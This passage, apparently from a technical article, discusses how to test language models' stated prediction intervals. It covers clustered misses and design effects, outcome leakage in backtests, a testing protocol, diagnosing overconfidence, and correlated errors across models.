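Misses that fall together within a round don't show that a model is miscalibrated, but they do make its coverage rate less reliable. Suppose a group contains m intervals, each with miss probability p, and the correlation between any two misses is r. Each result has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the number of misses is the sum of m such variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to r × p(1 − p):

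variance = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect, a standard tool in survey research. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective sample size. In the canal example, r is 1 and the design effect is 20, so the twenty intervals have an effective sample size of 1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals contained the answers to 79.1% of the news questions, a shortfall of 10.9 percentage points. The table shows how strong this evidence of undercoverage would be if the 1,000 questions fell into 20 groups of 50, with no correlation between groups.

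| Correlation within groups | Design effect | Effective sample size | Shortfall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 11.5 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 64 | 2.9 |

The groups and the correlations are assumptions, but in every row the shortfall is hard to explain by chance. Dividing Kupiec's statistic by the design effect gives a rough correction, which lowers it from about 104 to 6.6 when the correlation r is 0.3. Gemini would pass only if r exceeded about 0.53.

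Correlations measured on other benchmarks vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that the correlation between a model's success on related tasks was about 0.74 for school mathematics problems that were variants of one template and about 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. With these values, Gemini's shortfall would be 1.9 and 6.9 standard errors, respectively. These correlations are for correct answers rather than interval hits, so they show only that both low and high correlations are plausible.

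Estimating the correlation from the record itself works badly when there are few groups. Qiu tried a common method that repeatedly resamples whole groups. On the mathematics problems, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. On the programming tasks, they did so 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, compared several methods on grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

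Evaluators of intervals could use older models' misses to estimate the correlation before testing a new model. Qiu did something similar with the programming tasks, using the results of ten earlier systems to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary. The predictions were within 3% of the typical value when the tasks came from two or more projects. But Qiu warns that the formula also fits when groups merely differ in composition, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the misses share a cause.

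Adding events helps more than adding questions about the same events. If questions about the same event have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,000 questions split evenly among 200 events are equivalent to about 455 independent questions, roughly seven times as many as if they were split among 20 events.

Questions on unrelated subjects can depend on the same large event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics and the economy in 2025, many of which depended on the coming presidential election. A model that treated one election result as certain could give narrow ranges that nearly all contained the true values or nearly all missed them. If evaluators compare many models, the winner may be one that happened to guess the election correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend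 several test periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the dates on which questions resolve is not enough, because every forecast could still depend on the same election.

### Outcomes the model may already know

Collecting dozens of rounds takes years, so researchers often ask about past events and treat the answers as forecasts. But the outcomes may have leaked to the model, which lets it give narrow ranges that contain them and so improves both coverage and sharpness. Leaks can also create a false cluster of misses. If the outcomes leaked for the first half of a record but not the second, the model's miss rate will jump partway through, just as it did between geography and economics.

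Leakage is hard to recognize from scores alone. Evaluators often check for it by testing whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied a similar check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions, although they couldn't have memorized the answers. A model legitimately knows more about the period just after its training than about later months, and the resulting difference in scores looks the same as leakage.

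Zhang and Stadie suggest two better comparisons. The first is between the model's skill before and after its training data ends. Without leakage, skill should decline gradually over time, so a sudden drop at that date is a sign of leakage. The second is between the model and a similar one whose training ended before any of the outcomes. They also show that, if leaked information moves forecasts toward the truth, it helps most when the outcome was surprising. They studied yes-or-no questions, but the same is probably true of intervals. Since misses are surprising outcomes, leakage would tend to remove the misses that a backtest counts.

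#### Telling a model to forget

Some researchers tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether this works. They gave a model the US interest rate, inflation and economic growth on a past date and asked it to forecast one of them a year ahead, without using knowledge from the three years before that date or from after it. They then gave it the same figures and the same instruction but said the date was February 2030. A model that follows the instruction should make much the same forecasts both times.

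The study covered 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of the prompt. All three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed. The differences between the versions were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, for example, all three models made lower forecasts when the prompt included the real date, usually because they recognized the start of a recession.

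The models also failed a second version of the test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. One of Qwen3's answers, for a forecast dated August 2008, mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

A model might fail these tests because it responds to the date itself, not because it used future information. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month even when both dates were in the future, but Eliseev and Seleznev found that such effects were too small to explain most of the differences. Crises are also when losses repeatedly exceed value-at-risk limits, so a backtest that relies on this instruction is least trustworthy in the periods that matter most for testing clustering.

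*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks have moved away from questions about events before a model's training cutoff. This is safer, but a model may still have information from after its official cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that later stages of training may use newer data, and that providers sometimes add recent news to a model's standing instructions. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or starting from the model's release date.

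#### Leaks from searches and from the choice of questions

A search tool can reveal an outcome that the model doesn't know. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for material on about 390 old forecasting questions, using date filters to limit results to pages from before each question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some websites had updated old pages, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article.

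El Lahib and colleagues then tested a model on 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned such a page. Its average squared error was 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. With pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it, the error was 0.108.

Using a fixed collection of pages saved before the outcomes occurred prevents this. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes saving 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question at the time of the forecast. Qin and Andriushchenko's collection of articles served the same purpose.

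The choice of questions can also reveal information about the answers. Suppose an evaluator asks how many days a strike that began last month will last, but includes only strikes that have already ended. Given today's date, a model can calculate the longest possible answer. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the evaluation date.

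### Changes to the model during the record

A record collected over two years may cover more than one model. Providers replace models and revise the models' standing instructions, and FutureSearch warns that future models may keep learning from the news. If the old version missed 5% of the time and the new one misses 45% of the time, the misses in the combined record will again look clustered.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by requesting a specific version of the model instead of the newest one. If the provider withdraws that version, they should start a new record. Asking both versions the same questions for a few rounds before the withdrawal would show how much of any change in the miss rate comes from the model and how much from the news.

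### A protocol for testing stated intervals

1. Before the first forecast, choose the nominal level, the number of rounds, the tests and the result that will count as failure. An 80% or 90% level gives enough misses to test. To test each bound separately, ask for two specific quantiles, such as 5% and 95%.
2. Write questions about outcomes that nobody knows yet. For each one, name the source that will settle it and a date by which it will have an answer, whatever that answer is.
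3. Label each question with its subject and the main event it depends on. Choose many events with a few questions each.
4. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings. Save every answer with its date and the pages the model read.
5. Ask the questions in rounds, and wait for the outcomes of one round before starting the next. Give the model access to the latest news each time. For example, 24 monthly rounds of 40 questions give 960 intervals, worth about 325 independent ones if misses in the same round have a correlation of 0.05.
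6. If horizons must overlap, split the record into sequences in which each outcome is known before the next forecast.
7. Count misses above and below the intervals separately. Treat a refusal to give a range as a miss, but also report the number of refusals.
8. Run Kupiec's test on all the questions and on each subject, and divide the statistic by the design effect. If no earlier results are available for estimating the correlation, report the verdict for several plausible values.
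9. Test whether bad rounds follow bad rounds by shuffling whole rounds, after subtracting each subject's average miss rate.
10. Report the interval score next to that of a simple rule on the same questions.
11. Wait until the planned end of the record before running these tests. To monitor the model earlier, use e-values from the start.

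## When clustered misses show overconfidence

Suppose a model has answered 24 monthly rounds of questions, and its bad rounds tend to follow one another. The model may be overconfident, but several faults with different remedies can produce clusters of misses, and so can bad luck.

### Three faults and their traces

A model's intervals may be too narrow everywhere. If its errors follow a normal distribution and its 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be, it misses 41% of the time, whatever the month or subject. The model fails Kupiec's test because it misses far too often, but it usually passes the independence test because the misses are scattered.

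Misses can also cluster because the intervals don't widen when conditions worsen. A model that gives the same 6-pence range for petrol in calm and turbulent weeks will miss repeatedly once prices start to swing, with prices often landing both above and below the range. Its total number of misses may still be right, because the range is wider than it needs to be in calm weeks.

Many forecasts can also depend on one false belief. Suppose a model forecasts mortgage rates in twenty cities on the assumption that the central bank will cut interest rates. If the bank raises rates instead, all twenty outcomes may land above their intervals. If the model also forecast house prices, those would probably land below their intervals, so an evaluator who suspects a false belief should compare each miss with what the belief implies for that question.

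| Fault | Number of misses | When they occur | Side | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow everywhere | Too many | Scattered | Both | Widen every interval |
| Not widening in bad conditions | Possibly correct | In runs | Often both | Widen in bad conditions, narrow in calm ones |
| One false belief | Very many or very few in a round | Together, on related questions | The same, for similar quantities | Correct the belief or allow for its being wrong |

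An unforeseeable event can produce the same cluster of misses in one round as a false belief. Later rounds help to tell them apart. If the central bank has raised rates twice and the model still forecasts as if a cut were certain, its later misses are due to overconfidence rather than bad luck.

### From clusters to overconfidence

The argument that clustered misses show overconfidence has four steps:

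1. If 90% intervals are honest, each has a 10% chance of a miss given everything the forecaster knew, so nothing the forecaster knew can predict the misses.
2. Something known in advance did predict these misses.
3. The intervals therefore neglected information.
4. When that information pointed to danger, the intervals missed more than 10% of the time, so they were too narrow in those conditions.

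The opening step follows from the definition of conditional coverage. The others are open to objections.

#### What the model knew

A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of its past misses, so the evaluator may be able to predict misses from information that the model didn't have.

Suppose weekly price changes in the petrol market have a standard deviation of 1 penny in four-fifths of weeks and 4 pence in the rest, and the turbulent weeks come in spells that last five weeks on average. If a model sees only last week's price, the best 90% range it can give is that price plus or minus 2.82 pence, which misses 10% of the time overall. But the chance of a miss is 37% after a miss and 7% after a hit, so a typical record of 200 weeks would give an independence statistic of about 12, far above the cutoff of 3.84. Every range was right given what the prompt contained,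 so the fault lies in the setup, which showed the model only last week's price.

A forecaster who also knew whether last week's change had exceeded 2.82 pence should give a range of plus or minus 6.1 pence if it had and 2.2 pence if it hadn't. An evaluator can find out whether a model would make this kind of adjustment by asking the same questions with three versions of the prompt:

- the question and the usual background
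- the same, plus past outcomes
- the same, plus past outcomes and the model's own past intervals, each marked as a hit or a miss

The prompt with past outcomes alone is necessary because a list of past misses also shows how much prices have been moving. If the clusters disappear once past outcomes are included, the original prompt lacked information that the model could use. If they disappear only when the model's past intervals are added too, the model needed information about how wrong it tends to be. If they remain even then, the model failed to use information it was given, and the argument for overconfidence is much stronger. The evaluator should also compare interval scores, since a model could eliminate its misses by making every interval very wide.

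*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) is a precedent for putting a record in the prompt. It had GPT-5.4 predict how individual finance chiefs would rate their optimism about the US economy in a quarterly survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve. The prompt included up to 12 of the person's earlier answers and the model's earlier predictions for that person. Within a quarter, the predictions varied 90% as much as the real answers for people with such a history, but only 26% as much for people answering for the first time. These were predictions of opinions, not intervals, and the two groups contained different people. The prompt also supplied the answers and predictions together, so the comparison can't show whether seeing its own predictions helped the model.

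#### Prediction and hindsight

Almost any record contains a pattern that would have predicted some of its misses. An evaluator who tests 20 irrelevant, independent predictors at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It is safer to look for predictors in the first half of the record and test them on the second half.

*FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) examines classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of data. It uses held-out predictions to look for groups of cases where confident errors cluster, such as cases unlike the training examples. In some of its seven datasets, a small share of the predictions contained a disproportionate share of the confident errors, but in others such errors were too rare for a reliable answer. Prediction intervals may behave differently, but the same search could reveal misses that cluster by subject, which a test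 of time order would not.

A single cluster may also be bad luck. The Duke survey asks finance chiefs for an 80% range for the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. In early 2008, just before the worst of the financial crisis, none of the 280 ranges contained the return that followed. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) points out that calling such misses miscalibration "may be unfair" if the change in volatility was unpredictable. All 280 executives faced the same outcome, so their misses are little more evidence of overconfidence than one miss. If they had all given the same well-calibrated range, they would have had a 20% chance of missing together.

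A run of misses is much harder to attribute to luck when the forecaster learns each outcome before issuing the next interval. Well-calibrated 90% intervals then have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing on five given occasions in a row. One surprise can explain the first miss, but the forecaster has a chance to adjust before issuing each later interval.

#### Too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place

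Clustered misses show general overconfidence only if there are also too many misses in total. If average coverage is right but misses cluster, some intervals must be too wide. The fixed petrol ranges are too narrow in the turbulent fifth of weeks and too wide in the rest, so the problem is that they don't adapt to turbulence, not that the model is overconfident in general. Telling the model to be less confident would improve the ranges in turbulent weeks but make them worse in calm ones.

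A high miss rate can also come from intervals that are centered in the wrong place. During a period of rising inflation, if a model relies on last year's prices, outcomes may exceed its upper bound month after month. Its intervals then need to move up, not widen. Concluding that the intervals were too narrow requires evidence that their centers were reasonable.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

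The Duke survey also shows how forecasters behave when they can see their results. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analyzes 13,346 ranges from 40 quarterly rounds of the survey between June 2001 and March 2011. Only 36.3% contained the market's return, instead of the intended 80%. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns since 1950 spanned 42.2 points.

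The table compares markets with low and high expected volatility, as measured by the VIX. Any executive could have looked up this index, which is calculated from the prices of options.

| Surveys | Return below the range | Return inside (promised 80%) | Return above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Expected volatility below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
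| Expected volatility above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The executives seem to have had two of the faults. Their ranges were too narrow even in the calm period, and coverage was much worse when the VIX was high. They reduced their lower bounds in uncertain times, but not by enough.

General overconfidence is well established here, while poor adaptation to volatility is likely but less certain. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the overall coverage rate at 7.8 percentage points, after allowing for the overlap between one-year forecasts made every quarter. That implies an effective sample size of about 38, close to the number of surveys and far below the 13,346 ranges. The overall shortfall in coverage is still 5.6 standard errors. The 28-point gap in coverage between high and low volatility is only about 1.9 standard errors if each half is worth 19 independent forecasts.

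Boutros and colleagues followed individual executives for longer and examined 4,643 cases in which an executive answered again exactly a year later, when the earlier outcome was known. Those who had missed widened their next range by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from 12.3, while those who had hit narrowed theirs by 5.6 points. Past returns implied a range about 40 points wide, so at 2 points per miss an executive would need about 14 misses to reach that width. The response to a miss also faded with experience, from 3.0 points after the first miss to nothing by the ninth, and it was weakest among the executives whose ranges had been worst at the start.

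Seeing their record therefore didn't eliminate these forecasters' overconfidence. If a language model is given its own misses, the evaluator should measure how much the model widens its ranges, because a small widening may leave most of the overconfidence in place.

Chen and colleagues used the survey's wording when they asked ChatGPT for 80% intervals, but the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison between people and models. ChatGPT forecast individual shares in random months and had up to ten years of monthly returns in its prompt, while all the executives in a given survey forecast the same market return.

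### Forecasts of growth that stops

Rapid growth that suddenly ends is one identifiable condition that language models have trouble forecasting. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. The models stated the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of future values, and the researchers scored these forecasts with the CRPS, which grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

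They then compared forecast quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a measure of general ability. A positive rank correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

Some of the forecasts concerned a strategy game in which AI players build civilizations. The researchers stopped each game, described its state and asked the models to forecast later values, such as a civilization's population or treasury. More capable models did better at the nearest of seven horizons (correlation +0.67) but worse at the furthest (−0.42). The reversal appeared for the four quantities that often fall during a game, though it was statistically significant on its own only for the treasury. It didn't appear for the number of technologies, which can't fall, or for the overall score.

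The table shows the results for other data. In the main tests, the prompts contained only unlabeled numbers. The last column shows how much the correlation rose when the prompt included a description of what the numbers were. That column sometimes covers a slightly different set of models.

| Data | Correlation | Rise when the prompt named the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated epidemics | −0.62 | 0.24 |
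| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | 0.88 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | 0.86 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | 0.36 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had ended in a break, so these results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The measles data are better for that purpose because they include every usable season in each state from 1928 to 1962, 1,339 in total, whether or not the epidemic was severe. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64), and this relationship reversed only at longer horizons.

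#### Accelerating growth and the upper quantile

A sudden drop isn't enough to cause the reversal. When the researchers replaced the epidemics' accelerating growth with linear growth followed by a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, or +0.70 if the drop was permanent. Influenza, whose outbreaks grew less explosively, showed no reversal either. The study didn't include accelerating growth that continues, so it can't establish that the drop is necessary.

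The worse scores come mainly from the 90% quantile. More capable models detect accelerating growth and extend it further, which raises their 90% quantile. Their 10% quantile stays about as accurate as that of weaker models. For the quantities in the game that often fall, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90% quantile dropped from +0.78 at the nearest horizon to −0.57 at the furthest.

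The more capable models gave wider ranges, and the share of outcomes below their 90% quantiles was closer to 90%. But the models as a group were badly overconfident. On average, only 61% of outcomes at the game's furthest horizon and 21% of measles counts 16 weeks ahead fell below the 90% quantile. Outcomes above that quantile are outside the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile, so these 80% ranges covered at most 61% and 21% of outcomes.

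The measles figure also fits poorly with the paper's explanation that capable models lose points in the common cases where outcomes stay well below their raised upper quantile. For the average model, 79% of outcomes were above that quantile. A minority of enormous overestimates probably explains the result. The penalty for a 90% quantile is 0.9 times the distance if the outcome is above it and 0.1 times the distance if the outcome is below. If the outcome is 1,000 cases, the penalty is 450 points for a quantile of 500 and 99,900 points, or 222 times as much, for a quantile of one million. Several models had average errors above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best.

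Scores with a single threshold hide such overestimates. If the question is whether cases will exceed 5,000, a model that gives this a 40% chance gets the same score whether its upper quantile is 10,000 or 1,000,000. When Merrill and colleagues converted the game forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts, the correlation with capability was +0.50, compared with −0.51 for the same forecasts scored with the CRPS. Counting misses also hides the problem, because an outcome above the lower bound is a hit no matter how far it falls below the upper bound.

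#### Knowledge that didn't change the forecast

Telling the models what the data were helped most for COVID-19, where the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. That prompt gave the country and the starting date, so the improvement may reflect memorized data about the pandemic rather than more careful forecasting. For measles, adding one sentence that identified the numbers as data on a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. The sentence did not reveal the disease, the state or the year.

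For hyperinflation, naming the data made no difference, although the models knew about these episodes. When asked directly what was happening in each economy, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high. The argument from clusters depends on evidence like this, in which the model's own answer mentions the relevant possibility, but this is only one example.

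#### Whether the misses would come together

Merrill and colleagues did not test whether misses cluster, but their results give a reason to expect shared errors when one event stops growth in many places. All 19 house-price histories end in December 2005, shortly before a national downturn, so a model that extended every trend would forecast prices that were too high in many cities.

Those errors count as misses only if the outcome fell below the 10% quantile, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Capability had little effect on the lower quantile, so there is no clear reason to expect more capable models to miss more often after a break, even if their central estimates are further off. The measles data would allow a proper test. Each season covers 25 to 47 states, so an evaluator could group the misses by season and check whether they fell on the same side and whether bad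 seasons followed one another.

The researchers set reasoning to the minimum in nearly all the tests outside the game, which may have made some models look worse than they are. In the game, the 11 models that reasoned by default showed a slightly stronger reversal, of −0.56, but with so few models this could be due to chance. Giving three leading models more reasoning on 300 measles series helped somewhat at middle horizons but hardly changed their errors at 16 and 20 weeks. Minimal reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but these results provide little evidence about models released since.

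A separate experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 used sampled continuations instead of stated quantiles. After an epidemic broke, the instruction-tuned version's errors were at least ten times the original version's on 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. No series with steady linear growth showed such an increase at this horizon. Both size and instruction tuning therefore seem to contribute, at least for sampled forecasts from this family of models.

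### Different models, similar errors

When one model's intervals fail together, combining several models works well only if the models make different errors. The shared overstatements about call centers in *RehearsalBench* suggest that they often don't.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measures how strongly errors on the same puzzle are correlated, using 2.5 million answers that 15 open-weight models gave to 529 estimation puzzles. It expresses errors in powers of ten. The correlation was 0.59 between answers from two different models, so 30 answers with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. For two answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.91, which reduces the equivalent number to 1.10.

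Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its typical error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each puzzle, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. A mixture of five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6% compared with their separate averages, but was not significantly better than the best of the five.

All 15 models tended to guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. As with the news questions, sorting by the true answer would produce some of this pattern even for a good forecaster. The pattern typically accounts for only 17% of the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain much either, but Fortuna and Bertalanič can't tell whether the rest comes from similar training data or from the puzzles themselves. They tested only small and medium-sized models, with reasoning turned off, on existing facts.

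Larger models also tend to make similar errors on other kinds of question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions that asked for probabilities. Excluding questions whose answers might have leaked barely changed the average. Some correlation is unavoidable because every forecaster faces the same outcome. For example, two people who answered 50% to every question would make identical errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which mainly examines multiple-choice questions, finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Replacing weaker models in a group with better ones may therefore make the group's errors more alike.

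None of these studies counted joint misses of intervals, but we can use the correlation from the puzzles to estimate roughly how much averaging could improve coverage. Suppose five models' errors are normal, unbiased and equally large, and their 90% intervals are all half as wide as they should be, so that each interval covers 59% of outcomes. Averaging the five lower bounds and the five upper bounds keeps the width the same but makes the center more accurate. The table shows the resulting coverage.

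| Correlation between models' errors | One model | Average of five | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.59 | 59% | 68% | 72% |

With a correlation of 0.59, averaging more models would never bring coverage close to 90%. If the five intervals had been well calibrated, their average would cover about 96%, so averaging can also make intervals too wide. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the models share.

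Sampling one model repeatedly reveals even less about its uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.91 between answers, their scatter reflects only about 9% of the error variance. If the errors were normally distributed, the middle 90% of a very large number of answers would contain the truth about 40% of the time. The researchers used a low temperature of 0.4. A higher one would scatter the answers more, but the extra randomness would not show which of the model's beliefs are wrong.
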